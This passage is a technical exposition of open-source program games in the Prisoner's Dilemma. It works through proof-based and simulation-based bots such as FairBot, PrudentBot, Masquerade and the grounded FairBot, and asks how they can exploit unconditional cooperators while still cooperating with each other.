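A program that defects only against CooperateBot gains one unit there and loses three at level 1, which copies the defection. The bottom row shows PrudentBot's results. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and PrudentBot, finding no proof that level 1 will cooperate, defects too. Level 2 copies that defection, and the pattern continues at every higher level. Compared with a program that always cooperates, PrudentBot gains one unit at level 0 and loses two at every level above it. As before, exploiting CooperateBot is worthwhile only if CooperateBots are more than twice as common as the programs that respond to the exploitation.

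How common each kind of opponent is depends on where the opponents come from. Rocks and viruses act as fixed programs without anyone writing them, but someone has to write a protector or a level-5 simulator. So c is likely to be far greater than 2r among natural phenomena. The argument is weaker for tournaments, where people choose what to submit and may try to anticipate one another.

Reward and punishment also require information about the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues study program games with partial transparency, in which a program receives a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. If that distribution is the same whichever program the other player submits, no program can respond to how its opponent would treat CooperateBot. Each player is then effectively choosing a move in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection dominates.

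### Conditions for safe defection

Suppose that a player changes a program in just one respect, so that it defects against some opponent with which it used to cooperate. The change is sure to leave the player better off if four conditions hold:

- The opponent cooperates whichever program the player submits.
- No other program that the player might face changes its move because of how the player's program treats this opponent.
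- The payoffs include everything that the player cares about, such as the opponent's welfare and the cost of computation.
- The player's program has identified the opponent correctly.

Under these conditions, the player earns 3 instead of 2 against this opponent and the same as before against everyone else. This holds without any further assumption about rationality. The second condition is stricter than necessary, because defecting is still better despite some punishment if the gains from exploiting CooperateBots outweigh it, as they do when c + 2s is greater than 2r.

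The cold virus meets all four conditions. It does not predict whether its host will go out, nobody punishes people for staying at home with a cold, and few people care about the welfare of viruses. Barasz and colleagues add that negotiating with a virus might make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. The first condition would then fail, and staying at home could provoke the mutation the host wants to avoid.

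Reading the opponent's code can show only that the opponent cooperates unconditionally, so the program's author has to settle what other programs are in circulation and what the player values before submitting it. The program itself then has to identify the opponent. Defecting earns one extra unit against a real CooperateBot but loses two against a FairBot that would have cooperated.

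## Testing the opponent against a third program

A program can exploit CooperateBot only if it can tell that CooperateBot is its opponent. The simplest method is to carry a copy of CooperateBot's text and defect if the opponent's text matches. This check never mistakes a conditional cooperator for CooperateBot, but like CliqueBot's check, it misses every rewritten version of the program it looks for. The alternative is to prove something about how the opponent behaves, but it is hard to choose what to prove.

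### No program recognises every unconditional cooperator

No program can correctly decide, for every opponent, whether that opponent cooperates with everyone, although this is the obvious thing to prove. The limit follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem applies to properties that depend only on what a program does, however its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

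Unconditional cooperation is a good example of why this is so. The halting problem asks whether a given program P ever stops, and no program can solve it for every P. Now take any P and build a player Q from it:

```
Q(X):
    run P for as many steps as the text of X has characters
    if P has stopped by then: return D
    otherwise: return C
```

Suppose a program Q runs another program, P, for one step per character of its opponent's text, then defects if P has stopped and cooperates otherwise. Q always returns a move. If P never stops, Q cooperates with everyone. If P stops after a million steps, Q defects against every opponent whose text has at least a million characters, and anyone can pad a program to that length with comments. So Q is an unconditional cooperator exactly when P runs forever. A program that could always tell whether another program is an unconditional cooperator would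 therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

So a test that always finishes and never makes a mistake must leave some opponents undecided. For a proof search in PA, one such opponent is the Q built from a program P that looks for a contradiction in PA and stops if it finds one. PA is consistent, so P never stops, and this Q cooperates with everyone. But a proof of this in PA would also prove that PA is consistent, so PA contains no such proof. PA+1 proves that this Q always cooperates, but fails in the same way on a Q whose P looks for contradictions in PA+1.

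However, a player doesn't need to know how its opponent treats everyone. Filan (2026) interviewed Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Oesterheld said that a player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected. He thinks this is hard for a program to establish because the program makes only one move. If the program cooperates, "if I defected" is a false supposition, and reasoning from it can lead to strange conclusions.

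A program can avoid the supposition by considering only matches that have a definite outcome, which are the match it is playing and matches between its opponent and some third program.

### Why the opponent's move against the program is not enough

Barasz and colleagues found, to their surprise, that a modal agent must refer to other programs to behave as desired. They admit that such references feel "a bit clunky", and they had asked whether a carefully designed agent could do without them. Such an agent would have rank 0, meaning that its move depends only on what can be proved about the opponent's move against the agent itself. CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and ContraryBot all have rank 0.

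**Theorem.** If a modal agent of rank 0 and FairBot cooperate with each other, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Call the agent X. Its rule is a formula φ with one blank, which takes the statement that the opponent cooperates with X. For example, FairBot's own rule is φ(p) = □p. Let ⊤ stand for some trivially true statement. The proof then goes as follows:

1. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so PA proves [X(CB) = C] ↔ φ(⊤).
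2. FairBot cooperates with X if and only if □[X(FB) = C], so PA proves [X(FB) = C] ↔ φ(□[X(FB) = C]).
3. FairBot does cooperate with X, so PA must prove [X(FB) = C].
4. Whatever PA proves, it also proves to be provable, so PA proves □[X(FB) = C]. In PA, this statement is therefore equivalent to ⊤.
5. Putting ⊤ in its place in line 2 gives [X(FB) = C] ↔ φ(⊤). With line 1, this gives [X(FB) = C] ↔ [X(CB) = C].
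6. PA proves the left-hand side, by line 3, so it also proves [X(CB) = C].

FairBot cooperates with X only if X provably cooperates. But then FairBot's cooperation is provable too, and X can't distinguish it from CooperateBot. The two respond differently to a program that defects, but X cooperates. In the stage-by-stage calculation, both opponents have the value C against X at every stage, and a rank-0 agent has no other information about them. More searches or stronger proof systems don't help, because the proof works for any φ built from boxes.

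The theorem requires mutual cooperation. ContraryBot, the reverse of FairBot, cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot, but FairBot defects against ContraryBot.

To tell FairBot from CooperateBot, a program needs evidence from a match in which they behave differently. A check of how the opponent would play against a third program is called a probe. Neither CooperateBot nor FairBot works as the third program, because both possible opponents cooperate with each of them. DefectBot is the simplest program that works, although an earlier design called Masquerade used a range of programs.

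### PrudentBot

PrudentBot adds a probe to FairBot's rule:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    cooperation search: look for a proof in PA that X(PrudentBot) = C
    probe: look for a proof in PA+1 that X(DefectBot) = D
    if both proofs exist: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, since it never cooperates without a proof in PA that its opponent does.

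To calculate its matches, we have to write the probe in terms of the box. A proof of φ in PA+1 may use the consistency of PA as an axiom. Turning that axiom into an assumption gives a proof in PA of "if PA is consistent, then φ". So PrudentBot's rule is

[PB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D]).

At stage 0, □⊥ is true, so the assumption ¬□⊥ is false and the conditional inside the second box holds whatever X does. At every later stage, ¬□⊥ is true, and the conditional holds only if X defects against DefectBot. This gives two rules for the calculation:

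- The cooperation search succeeds at a stage if X has cooperated with PrudentBot at every earlier stage.
- The probe succeeds at a stage if X has defected against DefectBot at every earlier stage, leaving stage 0 out of account.

The match with DefectBot comes first because the others depend on it. Both searches succeed at stage 0 because there are no earlier stages, so PrudentBot has the value C at that stage. DefectBot has the value D at stage 0, so the cooperation search fails from stage 1 on, and PrudentBot settles at D.

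We can now list how each program plays against DefectBot, and whether it passes the probe:

| Program's move against DefectBot | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | fails from stage 2 |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D | succeeds at every stage |
| FairBot | C | D | D | D | succeeds at every stage |
| PrudentBot | C | D | D | D | succeeds at every stage |

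FairBot and PrudentBot each have a C in this table, but only at stage 0, which the probe ignores. CooperateBot's C at stage 1 counts, and the probe fails at every later stage.

PrudentBot's moves follow:

| PrudentBot's move against | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Settled | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D | 3 |
| DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D | 0 |
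| FairBot | C | C | C | C | C | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C | 2 |

Against CooperateBot, the cooperation search always succeeds, so the outcome depends on the probe, and PrudentBot defects from stage 2 on. Against FairBot or a copy of itself, the probe always succeeds, so the outcome depends only on the cooperation search, and the match runs exactly like one between two FairBots.

PrudentBot therefore earns one unit more than FairBot against CooperateBot, and the same as FairBot against the other three. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of the agents they define, some system PA+n can prove how they play against each other. The table shows that PA is enough to prove PrudentBot's cooperation, but proving its defection requires PA+1 against DefectBot and PA+2 against CooperateBot.

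PrudentBot can exploit an unconditional cooperator without proving that it is one. Q, the program described earlier, looks for contradictions in PA and cooperates with everyone, although PA cannot prove that it always cooperates. PA can still prove that Q cooperates with PrudentBot, because Q's calculation in any single match is finite and a proof can trace it. PA+1 is sound, so it cannot prove that Q defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects and earns 3. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because PrudentBot checks only two particular matches.

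An opponent that passes both of PrudentBot's checks cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, so it is not a fixed program. But it might still have cooperated if PrudentBot had defected. For instance, it might defect only against the exact text of DefectBot. Oesterheld called the probe "hacky" for this kind of reason. He finds it natural to assume that a program that cooperates with DefectBot isn't playing strategically, but he thinks how an opponent treats DefectBot is a very different question from whether PrudentBot's own defection would make it defect.

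### Why the probe needs PA+1

PrudentBot runs the probe in a different proof system from the cooperation search. If the probe ran in PA, PrudentBot would lose the cooperation of both FairBot and its own copies.

Call the version with both searches in PA the weak PrudentBot. Its probe no longer ignores stage 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the probe fails for FairBot from stage 1 on:

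| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak PrudentBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot | C | C | D | D | D |

The weak PrudentBot defects at stage 1 because the probe has failed. FairBot still cooperates at stage 1 because its opponent's only earlier move is a C. It defects from stage 2 on, and both programs earn 0.

This is because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA does not. The proof needs the consistency of PA as an axiom. Oesterheld describes this as a general obstacle for programs that analyse each other by proof.

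Two weak PrudentBots also defect against each other. Each cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0, so each fails the other's probe. Moving both searches up to PA+1 doesn't help. The cooperation search then ignores stage 0, so the program cooperates with DefectBot at stages 0 and 1. The probe ignores only stage 0, so it still fails because of the cooperation at stage 1. The probe needs to use a stronger system than the one in which the opponent looks for proofs of cooperation.

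PA+1 is the weakest system that meets this condition for FairBot and PrudentBot, but a programmer can use a stronger one. A probe in PA+n ignores all stages before stage n, so it also succeeds for FairBots that search in any system from PA+1 to PA+(n−1). Barasz and colleagues point out that a much stronger probe increases the number of programs PrudentBot might cooperate with, without making it less safe. PrudentBot remains unexploitable because its cooperation search is still in PA.

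The strength of the opponent's system also matters because, as Filan remarked to Oesterheld, a program that uses too strong a system is hard for others to prove things about. A program's author might therefore choose a weak system for the cooperation search, which others have to reason about, and a strong one for the probe.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Before he came to these details, Oesterheld gave a quick summary of PrudentBot. It checks whether the opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and if so it can defect. That conveys the idea, but taken literally it describes a different program. PrudentBot defects unless it proves that the opponent *defects* against DefectBot. A program that followed the summary would cooperate with a cooperative opponent unless it proved that the opponent *cooperates* with DefectBot. Call this program PresumeBot, since it presumes that opponents are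 responsive until it finds a proof that they are not:

```
PresumeBot(X):
    cooperation search: look for a proof in PA that X(PresumeBot) = C
    exposure search: look for a proof in PA that X(DefectBot) = C
    if the cooperation search succeeds and the exposure search fails: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

PresumeBot seems to have advantages. It needs only PA, and it doesn't penalise an opponent for being hard to analyse. It exploits CooperateBot, because PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA is sound, so PA can't prove that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The exposure search will therefore fail for FairBot, and one might expect PresumeBot and FairBot to cooperate.

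They defect. Barasz and colleagues do not discuss this program, so the calculation follows in full:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| Exposure search | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails | fails |
| PresumeBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against PresumeBot | C | D | D | D | D |

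At stage 0 every search succeeds, including the exposure search, so PresumeBot defects. FairBot defects from stage 1 on, because PresumeBot's D at stage 0 is always among the earlier moves. The exposure search fails from stage 2 on, as expected, but FairBot has already defected by then, so PresumeBot's cooperation search fails too. Both programs earn 0.

Giving FairBot a stronger proof system doesn't lead to mutual cooperation with PresumeBot. A FairBot that searches in PA+n ignores PresumeBot's moves before stage n. It cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot, up to and including stage n, because until then it has no moves to take into account. The exposure search therefore succeeds up to stage n+1, and PresumeBot defects at all of those stages. Its defection at stage n is the first move that this FairBot takes into account, so FairBot defects from stage n+1 on. Increasing n by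 one only delays the failure of the exposure search by one stage, so PresumeBot still defects at the first stage FairBot takes into account.

An argument that doesn't use stages gives the same result:

1. Suppose that PA+n were inconsistent. A FairBot that searches in PA+n would then find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and would cooperate with DefectBot.
2. PA could confirm this by tracing FairBot's search, so the exposure search would succeed and PresumeBot would defect.
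3. A proof that PresumeBot cooperates with this FairBot would therefore also show that PA+n is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA+n contains no such proof.
4. FairBot finds no proof that PresumeBot cooperates, so FairBot defects. PA is sound, so PresumeBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, and it defects as well.

PresumeBot defects against every modal agent, including its own copy, although it was meant to be more trusting than PrudentBot. At stage 0, it has the value D against all of them, as DefectBot does. Suppose that the two programs have matched up to some stage. A modal agent's move depends only on its opponents' moves at earlier stages, so every modal agent X has so far played the same against PresumeBot as against DefectBot. The cooperation search concerns X's moves against PresumeBot, and the exposure search concerns X's moves against DefectBot, so at the next stage either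 both succeed or both fail. PresumeBot cooperates only if the cooperation search succeeds and the exposure search fails, so it defects again. By induction, it matches DefectBot at every stage.

A program from the LessWrong post *Yet More Modal Combat* has the same problem. Instead of a third program, it uses two proof systems, one weak and one strong. It defects if the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates. Otherwise, it cooperates if the strong system proves that the opponent cooperates. The weak system is meant to prove cooperation only in obvious cases, such as CooperateBot. But a commenter pointed out that if the weak system is PA, this program and an ordinary FairBot defect against each other. FairBot cannot prove that the weak search fails, so it cannot prove that the program will cooperate. The post also suggests using a single system and limiting the weak search to short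 proofs. The other player could then confirm that the search fails by checking every short proof, since there are finitely many.

With unlimited searches, a program can get FairBot's cooperation only if it has the value C against FairBot at every stage, including stage 0, where every search succeeds. PrudentBot meets this condition because it cooperates when its searches succeed, but PresumeBot doesn't, because it cooperates only if one of its searches fails. PrudentBot therefore has to prove that its opponent is responsive, rather than assume it is until it finds evidence to the contrary.

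As a result, PrudentBot treats an opponent it cannot decide about like a fixed program. If its cooperation search has succeeded, it loses nothing by this, because the opponent does cooperate and PrudentBot earns 3 by defecting. PrudentBot loses out when the opponent is a conditional cooperator but PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. One example, from the comments under *Is there only one FairBot?*, cooperates if PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation. Such an opponent finds no proof that PrudentBot will cooperate, so it defects, and PrudentBot's cooperation search fails along with the probe. Both programs earn 0 where they could have earned 2, and PrudentBot's failed searches don't show that the opponent would have cooperated if it had found a proof.

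## Other ways to recognise a fixed program

PrudentBot judges its opponent by how it plays a single match against DefectBot. Other designs compare how the opponent plays against several programs, use two proof systems, reason about what a provable defection would lead to, or run the opponent's code. Most of them easily exploit CooperateBot, but they have trouble doing so while still cooperating with FairBot.

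### Masquerade

LaVictoire's Masquerade, which he designed in 2012, tries on simple programs like masks. It works out how DefectBot and FairBot would each fare against the opponent and picks the one that earns more. It then checks that the opponent would make the same move against Masquerade itself:

```
Masquerade(X):
    for each mask, DefectBot and FairBot:
        look for a proof of the moves that the mask and X make against each other
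    pick the mask that earns more
    if that mask earns more than 0:
        final check: look for a proof that X makes the same move against Masquerade
        if there is one: return the mask's move
    in every other case: return D
```

Each search starts in PA and moves up through PA+1, PA+2 and so on to a fixed limit. The results are:

| Opponent | DefectBot mask earns | FairBot mask earns | Final check | Masquerade's move | Masquerade earns |
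|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 2 | succeeds | D | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | not run | D | 0 |
| FairBot (revised) | 0 | 2 | succeeds | C | 2 |
| Masquerade | 0 | 2 | succeeds | C | 2 |

Masquerade needs the FairBot mask to cooperate with its own copy. An earlier draft used only the CooperateBot and DefectBot masks. Because that draft defected against both bots, a second copy of it calculated that cooperating would score −1 and defecting 0, so it defected.

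LaVictoire's next version made the set of masks too broad. It included every program that searches for a proof that its opponent will make a particular move and bases its own move on the result, such as ContraryBot, the reverse of FairBot. No mask earns more than 2 against FairBot, so Masquerade should have picked one that cooperates. But FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that Masquerade will, and to do that it must prove that no mask can exploit it to earn 3. FairBot's proof system cannot prove this, because such a proof would also establish the system's own consistency.

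LaVictoire tried giving the searches different strengths. When Masquerade used a weaker system to compare masks than to do the final check, it cooperated with FairBot but not with a copy of itself. He announced that the approach had failed, but later found a fix.

The repair revises FairBot and limits Masquerade's masks to DefectBot and FairBot, which removes troublesome masks like ContraryBot. At each level, starting with PA, the revised FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates, then for a proof that its opponent defects. It copies the first move it can prove, and goes up a level if it can prove neither. It checks for cooperation first so that two revised FairBots find the proof of mutual cooperation before the equally valid-looking proof of mutual defection.

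This lets FairBot search in strong systems without becoming unpredictable. A FairBot that looked only for proofs of cooperation would have to finish searching its strongest system before defecting against DefectBot, and only an even stronger system could prove that it would defect. The revised FairBot stops when it finds a short proof in PA that DefectBot defects, so PA+1 can prove the outcome. It can still search stronger systems against a harder opponent such as Masquerade, with which it cooperates, as PA+3 proves.

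The ordinary FairBot, which searches only in PA, does not cooperate with Masquerade. At stage 0 of the stage-by-stage calculation, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. At stage 1, Masquerade therefore finds that the DefectBot mask earns 3, and it defects. FairBot responds by defecting from stage 2 on, so both earn 0. The revised FairBot avoids this because it can also search in PA+2, which ignores stages 0 and 1.

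One reader suggested dropping Masquerade's final check. LaVictoire called the resulting program TrustingBot, because it assumes that its opponent will treat it like the mask it has chosen. Suppose the opponent cooperates with FairBot and defects against everyone else. TrustingBot finds that the FairBot mask earns 2, so it cooperates, but the opponent defects because TrustingBot is not FairBot. TrustingBot earns −1 and the opponent earns 3. Masquerade would have found no proof that this opponent cooperates with Masquerade, and would have defected.

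The final check prevents Masquerade from being exploited, but it does not correct a wrong choice of mask, so Masquerade can still mistake a conditional cooperator for a fixed program. Suppose an opponent cooperates with DefectBot and follows FairBot's rule against every other program. The DefectBot mask earns 3 and the FairBot mask earns 2, so Masquerade picks the DefectBot mask. It then finds no proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, because the opponent would do so only if Masquerade provably cooperated. Masquerade defects without going back to the FairBot mask, and both programs earn 0.

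Masquerade has an advantage over PrudentBot because it works from the payoffs. LaVictoire planned a version for other games that would try on a mask for every constant move, along with FairBot-like masks. Each FairBot-like mask would offer the opponent an outcome better for both players than some equilibrium, and fall back on that equilibrium if the opponent refused.

### A weak and a strong proof system

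One reader named the two-system program from *Yet More Modal Combat* EsotericBot, because it cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation is not obvious:

```
EsotericBot(X):
    weak search: look for a proof in a weak system that X(EsotericBot) = C
    if there is one: return D
    strong search: look for a proof in a strong system that X(EsotericBot) = C
    if there is one: return C
    otherwise: return D
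```

Suppose that the weak system is PA and the strong one is PA+1. The weak search then succeeds at a stage if the opponent has cooperated at every earlier stage, and the strong search does the same but ignores stage 0. EsotericBot's moves are:

| EsotericBot's move against | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Settled | EsotericBot earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D | D | D | D | D | 3 |
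| DefectBot | D | C | D | D | D | 0 |
| EsotericBot | D | C | C | C | C | 2 |
| FairBot | D | D | D | D | D | 0 |

The weak search always succeeds against CooperateBot, so EsotericBot exploits CooperateBot. EsotericBot also cooperates with its own copy. Each copy cooperates only if its weak search fails. PA cannot prove that a search in PA fails, so neither weak search finds a proof. PA+1 can prove that these searches fail, and both strong searches succeed.

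FairBot is different because it cooperates when a search *succeeds*. If FairBot cooperated with EsotericBot, it would have found a finite proof that EsotericBot cooperates. PA could check that proof, trace the rest of FairBot's calculation and conclude that FairBot cooperates. The weak search would then succeed and EsotericBot would defect, contradicting FairBot's proof. This is impossible because FairBot's proof system is sound, so FairBot defects. EsotericBot therefore finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, and also defects.

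The post's author was more optimistic and expected EsotericBot and FairBot to cooperate if FairBot's proof system was strong enough. The author's general condition for cooperation is that each program's strong system can prove that the other's weak search fails, with FairBot as a special case whose weak system proves nothing. But the argument above applies to every sound FairBot, whether it searches in PA or in something far stronger, because checking one finite calculation doesn't require a strong proof system. Even Robinson arithmetic, which lacks PA's axioms of induction, can do it, so using such a weak system for the weak search doesn't help either.

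The rank-0 theorem leads to the same conclusion, since EsotericBot consults only proofs about its opponent's move against EsotericBot. It treats easily proved cooperation as a sign of unconditional cooperation, but FairBot's cooperation would be just as easy to verify in PA as CooperateBot's. Only a limit on proof length in the weak search could distinguish the two bots.

### SharkBot

Oesterheld thinks a player should check whether its opponent would still cooperate if the player defected. A comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes a program called SharkBot that comes closer to doing this. It exploits opponents that would cooperate even if SharkBot's defection were provable. This seems a natural test for a program that searches for proofs, because such a program responds to what it can prove about the other player.

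SharkBot builds on a version of FairBot due to James Payor, which cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, then my opponent cooperates". SharkBot adds another search:

```
SharkBot(X):
    cooperation search: look for a proof in PA that
        if SharkBot's cooperation is provable, then X cooperates
    exploitation search: look for a proof in PA that
        SharkBot's defection is provable and X cooperates anyway
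    if the cooperation search succeeds and the exploitation search fails: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

SharkBot exploits CooperateBot. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so the exploitation search only needs a proof that SharkBot's defection is provable. If PA proves that SharkBot defects, it also proves that SharkBot's defection is provable, so the search succeeds and SharkBot defects. This argument can be formalised in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that SharkBot defects.

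The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot would cooperate with FairBot and with its own copy, and would exploit more opponents than PrudentBot does, but offered no proof. With unlimited searches in PA, it cooperates with FairBot and gets exploited:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharkBot | D | D | C | C | C |
| FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |

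The cooperation search succeeds, because "if SharkBot's cooperation is provable, then FairBot cooperates" is part of FairBot's rule. The exploitation search fails, because FairBot does not cooperate. SharkBot therefore cooperates. But PA cannot prove that the exploitation search fails, so FairBot finds no proof that SharkBot cooperates, and it defects. SharkBot earns −1 and FairBot earns 3.

Two SharkBots defect against each other. At stage 0 every statement counts as provable, so every search succeeds, including the exploitation search, and both programs defect. The conditional that the cooperation search tries to prove is false at this stage, because SharkBot's cooperation counts as provable but its opponent defects. The cooperation search therefore fails at every later stage.

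Payor's rule on its own is safe. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that the rule is equivalent to FairBot's ordinary rule, but the equivalence no longer holds once SharkBot adds a second condition. If SharkBot instead used FairBot's search for an outright proof of cooperation, it would be unexploitable, but it and FairBot would both defect.

No arrangement of these searches can produce the program the commenter hoped for, one that exploits CooperateBot and achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot. The argument behind the rank-0 theorem also rules this out for programs that consult proofs about their own moves.

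The post's writer suggested a related program that cooperates if it can prove both that its provable cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate and that its provable defection would lead the opponent to defect. The writer later concluded that the program's need for a consistency assumption seemed fatal. If the program searches for both proofs in PA, it exploits CooperateBot but also defects against FairBot. If it searches for the second proof in PA+1 instead, it cooperates with both.

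Participants in the discussion still hope that limited proof searches will do better. One suggests that a program that has found a proof of mutual cooperation should search somewhat longer for a proof that it could defect and still receive cooperation, and then stop. The opponent could then work out that the extra search fails. The participant had not checked the idea, and the discussion contains no proof that any version of SharkBot works.

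### Running the opponent's program

Proofs are not the only way to find out what an opponent will do. Howard rejected simulation because two programs that simulate each other never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking at its opponent at all. The result is the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε is a small probability such as 0.05:

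```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run X(GroundedFairBot) and return the same move
```

When two of these programs meet, each usually runs the other, which usually runs the first, and so on. But every run has a probability ε of immediately stopping and returning C. If ε is 0.05, a chain has 20 runs on average and about a 0.6 per cent chance of having more than 100. Every run above the last one copies its move, so the two programs always cooperate.

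Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's unconditional C corresponds to tit for tat's first move, and it makes the program slightly exploitable in the same way. The program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so on average it earns −ε and DefectBot earns 3ε. An opponent that cooperates earns 2, so defecting earns less than cooperating as long as ε is below two thirds.

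The method needs no proofs, so Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, recommend it for opponents such as large neural networks, about which it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything. Its drawback is running time, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also notes. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but the chains longer. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld suggested that a clever compiler could remove much of the wasted computation by detecting that each run of a grounded FairBot only passes a C up the chain. If the opponent's own code runs forever, the program still finishes only with probability ε.

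Simulation and proof also work together. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that the grounded FairBot and the proof-searching FairBot cooperate:

1. If PA proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. This is FairBot's rule.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then the grounded FairBot cooperates. It either returns C immediately or copies FairBot's move.
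3. Together, these say that if PA proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the grounded FairBot cooperates.

To reason in PA about a program that makes random choices, we can treat the random numbers as part of its input. We then need to consider only two cases, one where these numbers make the program stop and one where they do not.

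PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the grounded FairBot does not always defect against DefectBot. If PrudentBot required proof that its opponent always defects against DefectBot, it would mistake the grounded FairBot for a fixed program and defect. Oesterheld therefore requires only proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the grounded FairBot then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, for example, a threshold of 0.9 is low enough but 0.99 is too high. With a lower threshold, PrudentBot accepts grounded FairBots with larger values of ε, but also other opponents that often cooperate with DefectBot.

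### Adding a probe to a simulation

The grounded FairBot copies CooperateBot's move, so it earns 2 where it could have earned close to 3. One could try to fix this with a simulated probe. The program would still return C with probability ε. Otherwise it would first run the opponent against DefectBot, defect if the opponent cooperated there, and follow the grounded FairBot's rule if not.

Oesterheld warned Filan that a program that runs several simulations may never finish, because each one can start several more. With two at every level, simulations start faster than they stop unless ε is at least one half. The probe avoids this because DefectBot doesn't simulate anything. When a program does need to run several simulations of players that also simulate, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give all the simulations the same list of random numbers, so that they all stop at the same level.

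But a single probe is unreliable. When the program meets its own copy, the copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and the program then mistakes it for CooperateBot. Each run in the chain stops with C with probability ε and with D with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chain therefore returns C with probability 1/(2 − ε), which is only slightly more than one half when ε is small. Making ε smaller does not help, because it reduces the chances of the correct and mistaken endings by nearly the same factor.

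Repeating the probe does help. If the program runs it three times and defects only if the opponent cooperates every time, mistakes become far rarer than correct endings. With ε at 0.05, the average payoffs are:

| Program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Own copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded FairBot | 2 | −0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| With one probe | 2.95 | −0.05 | 1.03 | −0.05 |
| With three probes | 2.95 | −0.05 | 1.995 | −0.05 |

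The last column shows a problem that repeating the probe cannot fix. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so it passes the simulated probe every time. But to cooperate, FairBot must prove that the probing program will cooperate, which requires proving that FairBot itself defects against DefectBot. PA cannot prove this, so FairBot defects, and the probing program copies it unless it happens to return C at the start. PrudentBot avoids the problem because its probe only requires a proof in PA+1, and PA can verify that such a proof exists.

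In the same interview, Oesterheld mentioned that a grounded FairBot could first run a simpler check and defect if the opponent's code never reads the other player's program. Such an opponent is fixed, so the check never misclassifies a conditional cooperator as fixed, but it misses fixed programs that read their input and cooperate regardless. Oesterheld considers such checks useful for winning tournaments but unsatisfying as a solution.

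He also described a setting where "what if I defected?" has a clearer meaning. In this setting, programs can run each other but cannot read each other's code. A player can run the opponent and return D whenever the opponent calls the player's program. CooperateBot still returns C, while a grounded FairBot nearly always returns D. This tests how the opponent responds to the player's own defection, without using DefectBot as a stand-in, but the setting rules out every method that relies on proofs about the opponent's code.

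## Proofs that mislead an agent about its opponent

A program could also try to prove statements about what each of its moves would earn, such as "if I cooperate, I earn 2" and "if I defect, I earn 3", and play the move with the best proved result. This design needs no third program and works in any game. But the program can find a valid proof that makes it treat a conditional cooperator as DefectBot.

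The trouble comes from how arithmetic treats "if". The statement "if φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false, whatever ψ is. A program makes only one move, so every "if" statement about what it earns by making the other move is true. If it defects, then "if I cooperate, I earn 2" and "if I cooperate, I earn −1" are both true.

### Five dollars or ten

In the standard example, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the agent as a short program with access to its own code and to the rule that determines its payment. The program looks for a proof that "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", with x greater than y. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten otherwise.

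If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, because it finds a proof that taking the five gets it 5 and taking the ten gets it 0. When it acts on this proof, it does get 5, and the claim about the ten is vacuously true because the agent does not take the ten. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and this implication is provable in the agent's proof system from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof.

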